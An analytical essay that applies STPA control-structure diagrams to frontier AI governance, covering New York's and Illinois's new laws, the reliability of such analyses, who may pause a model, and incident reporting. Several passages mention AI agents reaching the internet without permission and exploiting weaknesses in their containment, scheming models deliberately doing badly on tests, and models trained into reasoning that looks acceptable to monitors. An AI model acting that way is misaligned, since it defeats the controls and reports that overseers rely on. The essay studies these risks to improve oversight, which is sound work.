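Two state laws create links that none of the diagrams includes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits.

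| Law | New link | Type | Where it would enter a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Large developers register with the state | Feedback | An arrow from the developer up to New York |
| RAISE Act | Developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Feedback | Beside Carlucci and colleagues' row for California's incident report |
| RAISE Act | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Control action | An arrow from New York down to the developer |
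| SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Feedback | A new box for the auditor, between Illinois and the developer |

Registration gives the state a list of the companies it is supposed to monitor. Without that list, a regulator's process model might not include a developer that had recently passed the revenue threshold.

The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but still slow compared with an AI agent. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 25,920 in 72 hours and 129,600 in 15 days. A report at either speed helps officials learn from an incident, warn other companies and decide whether to investigate, but it comes too late to help anyone stop the agent. The 72 hours also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so the deadline doesn't limit the time a company takes to understand what it is seeing. A developer must also decide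 that an incident is serious enough to count, and Covino and colleagues doubted that even the July attack met that bar.

The auditor would be the sensor in Barrett and colleagues' loop. An analyst would need to find out who chooses the auditor, who reads the report, and what happens after a bad one. The link closes a loop if the state can act on the findings, but it looks like existing voluntary testing if the developer picks the auditor and a bad report has no consequences.

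An annual audit suits slow faults, such as the gradual growth of an agent's list of permitted commands. It is much weaker against sudden changes, because a clean report in January gives little information about a model that the company installs in February.

An analyst would also have to draw one developer beneath several state authorities. A company might report the same incident to California and New York on different timetables, then discuss it with an auditor under Illinois law. Analysts using STPA examine cases where two controllers act on the same process, because each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Arrows between the states would show whether they share information. None of the links in the table is an order to stop a model, so only the company could fill the empty row for pausing one.

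### Whether two analysts would draw the same thing

Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to open an analyst's judgements to inspection. That defence works for a reader of a single analysis, but a regulator comparing analyses of two companies would also need to know how much of the difference came from the analysts rather than the companies.

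There is little direct evidence about STPA. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) checked whether the same person got the same results on separate occasions, but not whether different people agreed. Analysts found more risks with STPA than with two other methods, but its reliability was weak to moderate.

Better data exist for CAST, the STAMP method for analysing past accidents. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes workshops in Australia where safety practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in which an Uber automated car killed a pedestrian. Each participant received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, and a list of 17 factors that contributed to the crash. They had to match each factor to a link and classify the fault.

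The researchers made 90 comparisons between ten experienced participants. The typical hit rate was 0.57, so a little over half of one analyst's choices matched another's. The typical correlation was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers wanted 0.80 on both measures. CAST still did clearly better than the two other methods in the study, which scored 0.31 and 0.34 for correlation.

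Thirty participants also repeated the analysis after four weeks, and their average hit rate against their own earlier answers was 0.54. The groups differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to have agreed with themselves about as poorly as with each other. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from a confusing list of fault types and brief training, which would be easier to fix than real differences of opinion.

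These results probably overstate the agreement to expect when the method is applied to frontier AI, because the participants did not have to draw anything and drawing is the main task in the frontier studies. The researchers say that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn. The same article cites a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams used AcciMap, a method that maps an accident's causes across the levels of a system. The teams drew 15, 21 and 31 causal links.

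*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) gives a more encouraging figure. It compares separate analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two analyses that used STAMP shared 65 per cent of the causes they identified, and two that used AcciMap shared 38 per cent. But the STAMP figure comes from a single pair of analyses, of an accident that had already happened. Analyses that used different methods shared as little as 8 per cent of their causes, so the choice of method may affect the results even more than the choice of analyst.

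A standard template might improve agreement between analysts. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which covers software that adjusts itself while it runs, notes that analysts' perspectives affect the control structure, which then has a large effect on the results. The researchers wrote steps for deriving a standard structure and found that following them sent them back to their sources to confirm details, but they didn't test this with several analysts. A template that stops at the company's boundary would also lead everyone who uses it to leave out the government.

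Mylius hopes that language models can take over more of the work, but their analyses would vary too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that when models from five vendors ran STPA on the same kinds of hardware system, the most thorough was more than three times as thorough as the least. In another test, a model analysed the STPA software itself. The software automatically created a slot for each of the four ways that each control action could be unsafe, giving 156 slots, and the model linked every one to a hazard. Those slots covered only the 39 control actions it had identified, so coverage would still have appeared complete if the model had overlooked a fortieth.

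The frontier studies seem to agree on some points, such as the shutdown that comes too late, but they are not independent. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both Barrett and colleagues' paper and Carlucci and colleagues' paper. Both teams thank Mylius for his help, and Carlucci and colleagues also cite his analysis.

A proper test would take little work, because Carlucci and colleagues published the written description of a generic developer from which they built their table. A team that had not read their findings could build its own table from the same text. If the new team named 12 controllers and nine of them matched the original 15, the two lists would contain 18 different controllers and share half of them. Comparing the blank entries would be even more informative. If the second team found someone with the authority to pause a model where the original table has a blank, the gap would come from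 the first team's reading and not from the companies' documents.

### Rivals with nobody above them

One objection to control structures is that they have a single top level, while much of the danger from frontier AI arises between parties with no common superior, such as companies racing to release models or governments that fear each other's progress. In the world-economy diagram, for example, the only thing above the United States and China is the "global polity", which is not a body that can issue rulings.

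The objection is weaker for companies than for states. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but California has authority over both, so a diagram can place them side by side under one controller. It can also show how they affect each other through prices and release dates as sideways influences. Barrett and colleagues sketch such links between neighbouring systems but leave them out of their analysis.

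For states, the best reply is that a diagram can still show faults in what each side knows, even if nobody is in charge of both. The world-economy chapter does this with computing power. American and Chinese security agencies watch each other's data centres and chip factories, and each interprets the other's building as preparation for attack, though each might be building because it fears being shut out. In STPA's terms, both have a faulty process model and neither has feedback that could correct it. The chapter proposes international inspections, which would supply that feedback without putting anyone in command.

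This reply is only partly right, because STPA can identify the missing inspections but can't tell whether two rivals would accept them or keep to the agreement. Suppose two companies would each delay a risky release by three months if they were sure the other would too. An analyst can find that each company releases too early because it fears the other, and that nobody can bind both. Whether a private agreement would hold depends on what each company would gain by cheating and how soon the other would notice. Answering that requires game theory, because a control structure doesn't represent payoffs. A government negotiating with a rival could use the diagram to decide what to verify, but would need other methods to decide what to offer.

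### Keeping a drawing current

The diagrams are partly out of date because frontier AI changes faster than analysts publish. The world-economy chapter uses an institute's old name, and Carlucci and colleagues worked from a version of Anthropic's scaling policy that the company has since replaced. None of the diagrams includes the system for halting its research models that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack.

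Diagrams that name roles stay accurate longer than diagrams that name organisations. Mylius's example of a security team's late shutdown applies to a company whatever model it runs and whatever it calls the team. A diagram for a regulator needs real names so that people know which office to contact. An analyst could draw the roles once and keep a dated list of who fills them, so that if an institute were renamed, only the list would need updating.

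A harder problem is that a link can stop working while the diagram stays accurate. Leveson (2003) addressed this by adding system dynamics models to a static control structure. These models simulate quantities that build up or decline over time, so an analyst can see what happens as conditions change.

In a static diagram, the arrow from human reviewers to AI-written code looks the same whether or not the reviewers can keep up. Suppose agents produce 100 changes this week and 5 per cent more each week after that, while reviewers can check 120 a week. The reviewers keep up for the next three weeks. In the fourth they face almost 122 changes and fall slightly behind. By the end of the tenth they face 163 a week and have a backlog of about 150, which is more than a full week's work. The company then has to delay the code, hire reviewers or let people check less carefully.

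None of the diagrams in the table comes with a simulation of this kind. The arithmetic is easy, but it needs figures that developers keep private, such as how many changes the agents write and how many a reviewer can check properly. A company could run the model on its own figures each month, but an outside analyst would have to guess them unless an auditor or regulator had the right to request them.

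## Which gaps other governance analyses had already found

Most people who look for weaknesses in frontier AI oversight use methods other than control structure diagrams, such as comparing companies' safety frameworks, reading statutes, or borrowing practices from industries like nuclear power. Some of them found the same weaknesses that the diagrams show, in a few cases a year or more earlier.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., February 2025) adapted risk management from industries such as aviation for AI developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., April 2025) said that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the published policies of 12 developers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., April 2026)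 proposed what developers should tell regulators about the models they use internally.

Carlucci and colleagues published after all four earlier analyses and cite three of them. One co-author, Jakub Kryś, works at SaferAI, where Campos led work on the earlier framework. So where the findings overlap, the diagrams only weakly confirm those analyses.

| Gap | Diagram | Verdict | What the diagram added |
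|---|---|---|---|
| No publicly named role that can pause a model | Carlucci and colleagues | Known, made more precise | Separates approving a model from withdrawing one already in use |
| Rules that limit an AI agent, with no named author | Carlucci and colleagues | Partly new | Shows why code review won't notice the rules loosening |
| Oversight that arrives too late | Mylius; Carlucci and colleagues | Known, made more precise | Traces the delay in one stop command to its causes |
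| Incident information filtered by developers | *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* | Already established | Very little |
| Concentration through compute contracts | *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* | Already established | A rule that would apply when the parties sign |

### Who may stop a model

METR found that nine of the 12 policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These conditions are only useful if someone has the authority to act on them. In the passages METR quotes, Microsoft writes that "we will pause" if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, and the Emirati company G42 writes that development "must be paused", but neither passage identifies who gives the order.

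OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer, because it makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for all final decisions, including whether a deployment goes ahead. Stix and colleagues note that the framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, so an auditor could name the person who decides to start using such an agent. It is less clear whether the same clause covers withdrawing a model that staff have relied on for months, which is the decision that has no controller in Carlucci and colleagues' table.

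Others had already complained more broadly that developers don't assign responsibility clearly. Campos and colleagues had called for each developer to have a risk owner, one person responsible for managing a particular risk. They also wanted the board to oversee senior managers' decisions about risk and auditors to be independent enough to challenge those decisions.

Stix and colleagues proposed two bodies for internal deployment. A team of staff would test each model before anyone in the company used it, limit access to it, and write a report. A separate board, preferably of outside experts, would read the report and make the final decision. If models became a matter of national security, government officials could sit on the board instead.

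They acknowledge that an outside board's power depends on who can dismiss it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board. In STPA's terms, a company that can dissolve its own overseers controls its controller. A diagram with only a downward arrow from the board to the company would omit this.

### Who writes the agent's rules

In Stix and colleagues' design, the same board writes a usage policy for each model, specifying which staff and other AI systems may use it and for what purposes. The board audits those permissions regularly, especially after near misses. The policy could also cover what an AI research system may do. Stix and colleagues therefore proposed making a board responsible for these rules about a year before Carlucci and colleagues reported that public documents didn't identify who was responsible.

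Part of the idea came from other industries. Under American rules on new chemicals, for instance, a company that wants to test-market a substance should state the maximum number of people who will receive it.

Earlier work had also partly identified the slow loosening of rules. Delaney and colleagues observe that developers constantly change internal models, through short-lived variants and small additions, and that these changes can add up to a system much riskier than the one the company assessed. Under their proposal, adding a single tool wouldn't trigger a new report, but a report every three months would cover the accumulated changes.

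The other analyses focus mostly on what the model can do. Carlucci and colleagues looked at the rules around the model and found that code review doesn't show how far those rules have loosened over time. None of the other analyses makes this point, so it has the best claim to be new. It is a modest finding, though, because any company that has managed staff passwords and permissions for a few years will have met the problem.

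### Oversight that arrives too late

Leveson had written about delays in control loops two decades before anyone drew a control structure diagram of a frontier AI company, and by 2025 people often complained that regulators were slow. That June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warned that rules tied to a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, may quickly become out of date. The world-economy chapter's scenario about ageing thresholds makes the same point and gives a rate at which the thresholds become outdated.

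Regulation can also take effect late. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) found that obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. Stix and colleagues had earlier examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read to cover internal use, because "deploy" need not mean public release. The two findings are compatible, since a law that could cover internal use may still impose few requirements on it.

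Delaney and colleagues show how much this matters with the dates for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. If a developer in that position had sent California its quarterly summary of internal risks on 20 February, the next one would have been due on 20 May, six weeks after the announcement.

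Delaney and colleagues propose that developers submit a new safety case within 14 days when a more capable model undermines the old one. If the 14 days had started on 24 February, the deadline would have been 10 March. Regulators would have known four weeks before the public, but staff would already have been using the model for two weeks. They also say a developer should make the case for safety whenever it deploys a substantially more capable model internally, so a careful company would write it before the deadline.

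The diagrams added the most at the shortest timescale. Delaney and colleagues say in general terms that the speed of automated research could strain human oversight. Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues asked what could delay a single command, the order to stop an agent. This led to questions a company can answer, such as how long an alert waits in a queue and who can overrule the security team.

As a remedy, Stix and colleagues had already suggested software that limits an agent's rate of activity and locks it out automatically when it breaks the usage policy. They also suggested daily usage reviews by the board. These reviews could help spot trends, but only the automatic lockout could interrupt an agent while it was causing harm.

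### What developers choose to report

Both Stix and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues quote a sentence from the January 2025 International AI Safety Report: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Kwon and Casper explain why this is worse than ordinary corporate secrecy. When a public product misbehaves, users notice and complain, and the company often improves it, but a model that only employees use doesn't get this feedback.

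The world-economy chapter describes the same fault, in which the developer frames the evidence before anyone else sees it. The description is fair, but by 2025 this was common knowledge among people who work on AI governance. The chapter's main remedy is to have an independent body evaluate models before release, which wouldn't cover models that the company never releases.

Delaney and colleagues offer more practical ways to make a filtered report less misleading:

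- The company should include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion that the model is safe.
- If it leaves out a recommended kind of evidence, it should explain why. METR did this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5, stating that the model's limited abilities as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary.
- It should report odd behaviour at a deliberately low threshold, so that warning signs reach regulators before anyone has confirmed that something is wrong.

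Without the second rule, a regulator can't tell whether a company skipped a test on purpose or forgot it. The third could have been useful before July 2026, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator might still have missed such a report among many others. Delaney and colleagues concede that reporting isn't enough, and that its value depends on regulators being able to assess the reports.

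### Contracts for computing power

None of these analyses covers long contracts for computing power, because they are about safety, not competition. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, warned in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* that deals like Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, could affect other developers' access to computing power.

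This weakens the chapter's explanation more than its facts. The author blames a process model that leaves out contracts, but staff at at least one authority were considering contracts. In their case no control action followed, so the fault must lie in the law, the burden of proof or the willingness to bring a case. The chapter's rule reserving capacity for newcomers could still help.

Stix and colleagues describe a route to concentration that such a rule would not cover. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a developer has. A company whose models can do some of their work improves its next models faster, which widens its lead and gives it a reason to keep its best models to itself. This requires no merger or exclusive contract, and outsiders may not even have a product to examine.

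### An organisation chart beside a control loop

A map of who is involved in AI governance is easy to mistake for a control structure. Future of Privacy Forum's 2024 chart *EU AI Act — Governance Architecture and Implementation Framework* is a good example. It shows the bodies that the European Union's AI Act creates or uses, and has three levels: EU bodies, national authorities, and the companies they regulate. Labels on the links include "appoints members", "selects experts" and "monitors, supervises, investigates".

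Here is one of those links beside one row of Carlucci and colleagues' table, in which a person decides on commands that an agent may not run by itself:

```
  ONE LINK ON THE CHART           ONE CONTROL LOOP

       AI OFFICE                 HUMAN APPROVER
           |                      |          ^
           | monitors,            | approve  | the blocked
           | supervises,          | or deny  | command, with
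           | investigates         |          | its context
           v                      v          |
    AI MODEL DEVELOPERS          AGENT'S COMMANDS
```

The link on the left combines monitoring, which brings information up to the AI Office, with supervision, which may include giving orders. A control structure would need a separate arrow for each. The loop on the right shows what the approver sees before deciding, so an analyst can ask whether the approver gets enough context, or gets so many requests that approval becomes automatic.

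The European Commission appoints the members of an Advisory Forum, but the Forum only gives opinions, so in a control structure it would mainly be a source of feedback. The appointments would matter mostly because they might make the Forum hesitate to criticise.

The chart works well for a company's lawyer, who needs to know which authority does what. Its text also describes some of the feedback that a control structure would include. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents, and a panel of scientists alerts the AI Office to systemic risks. Someone redrawing the chart as a control structure would still have to find out how the AI Office learns about a model that a company uses only internally.

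*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unsolved problems and identifies who is best placed to work on each, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators. Being well placed to solve a problem doesn't give anyone authority over the people who cause it, so this list can't show a missing control either. It can help an analyst who has already found a gap work out who could fill it.

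### What the diagrams missed

The most obvious omission is any estimate of how likely or how severe each hazard is. Campos and colleagues start from that estimate and want each developer to state a risk tolerance, preferably as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. For comparison, US aviation rules allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Such numbers would let a company rank its hazards. Suppose it thinks a late stop has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing $20 million in damage, and a list of permitted commands that has grown far too long has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion. The expected losses are $1 million and $5 million a year, so the less likely hazard deserves attention first. Both probabilities are invented for this example. Carlucci and colleagues refuse to rank hazards from public documents because they would have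 to invent the probabilities too.

Campos and colleagues accept that risk can't yet be fully quantified. In the meantime, they propose setting a numerical probability limit for a described scenario, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then set two linked thresholds, one for the model's abilities and one for the strength of its safeguards.

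Under their method, the imaginary company that releases any model scoring below 20 per cent on hacking tasks would have had to justify that limit. It would need a risk tolerance, a measure of how well its safeguards work, and an argument that those safeguards keep the risk within the tolerance at a score of 20 per cent. STPA can reveal that the safety officer has an outdated score, but it can't determine whether the limit itself is right.

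Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. None of the diagrams includes this control action, although Barrett and colleagues discuss governments that disagree about acceptable risk.

Delaney and colleagues divide the evidence about a dangerous model into means (whether it is able to cause harm), motive (whether it is inclined to) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would give it the chance). They ask the same questions about employees who might misuse a model.

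In these terms, the company diagrams are mostly about opportunity. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on limited ability to weaken first as models improve. Controls also become less reliable once a model is better than people at software and hacking, because it may find weaknesses in the systems that contain it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. In the long run, Delaney and colleagues expect the argument to rest mainly on motive, which a control structure addresses least.

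Motive is also hard to measure. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticises five developers' frameworks for falling short of what mature industries expect. It adds that the systems those industries assess can't actively subvert the assessment. Stix and colleagues want companies to test first for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on every other test.

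Mylius's diagram includes a deceptive agent, but a diagram won't show whether a real model is deceptive or whether a sensor still works. For example, Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their written reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable to monitors, but the feedback arrow would look the same before and after the training.

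The diagrams also include little about malicious employees. Barrett and colleagues leave out malicious people, and the developer in Carlucci and colleagues' paper doesn't design its security to resist sophisticated insiders. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies confidentially tell regulators how many people can use model versions that lack the usual safety filters.

Only the company diagrams leave out competition. The world-economy chapter includes investors who press developers to release models quickly. Stix and colleagues expect competition to also lead developers to withhold models that speed up research. An analyst who relied on the chapter would look for hasty releases and might not ask about models that developers keep to themselves.

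### STPA against older methods

Many of the diagrams' findings also appear in analyses that didn't use STAMP, so the case for drawing the diagrams depends partly on whether STPA finds faults that other methods miss. The best-known practical evidence is the Google pilot that Mylius cites, which Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. If each worked half of every week, the pilot took about five months of one person's time, a small effort if it would have prevented four major incidents.

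That number is a judgement made after the incidents, and Mylius doesn't mention a second team studying the same services with an older method. The pilot therefore shows that STPA can be worth its cost to a software company, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

Other researchers have compared the methods directly, with mixed results. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had students apply STPA, fault trees (which trace an accident back to combinations of failures), and failure mode and effects analysis. The students identified more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA than with either of the other methods, but STPA took them longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, then at the University of Stuttgart, have developed software for STPA, so they were not neutral. Experienced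 engineers may also get different results from students.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied failure mode and effects analysis and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars. They concluded that the two methods delivered similar results. This doesn't fit the STPA developers' claim that their method always finds everything the older methods find and more.

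For AI, the only evidence is one comparison by Rismani and colleagues on an image generator. Carlucci and colleagues rejected the older methods on principle, without running a comparison. They argued that fault trees and event trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also rejected hazard and operability studies, which look for deviations at each step of a process, because these assume well-defined steps with a clear purpose and no adversary.

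The argument about triggering events is convincing for slow problems such as a growing list of permitted commands. It is weaker for a late stop, because the agent's harmful action is an obvious trigger. An engineer using failure mode and effects analysis would ask how the stop command could fail, and "arrives too late" is a standard answer. The research leaders who block the shutdown in Mylius's example would be harder to find with this method, because they aren't a component of the shutdown system.
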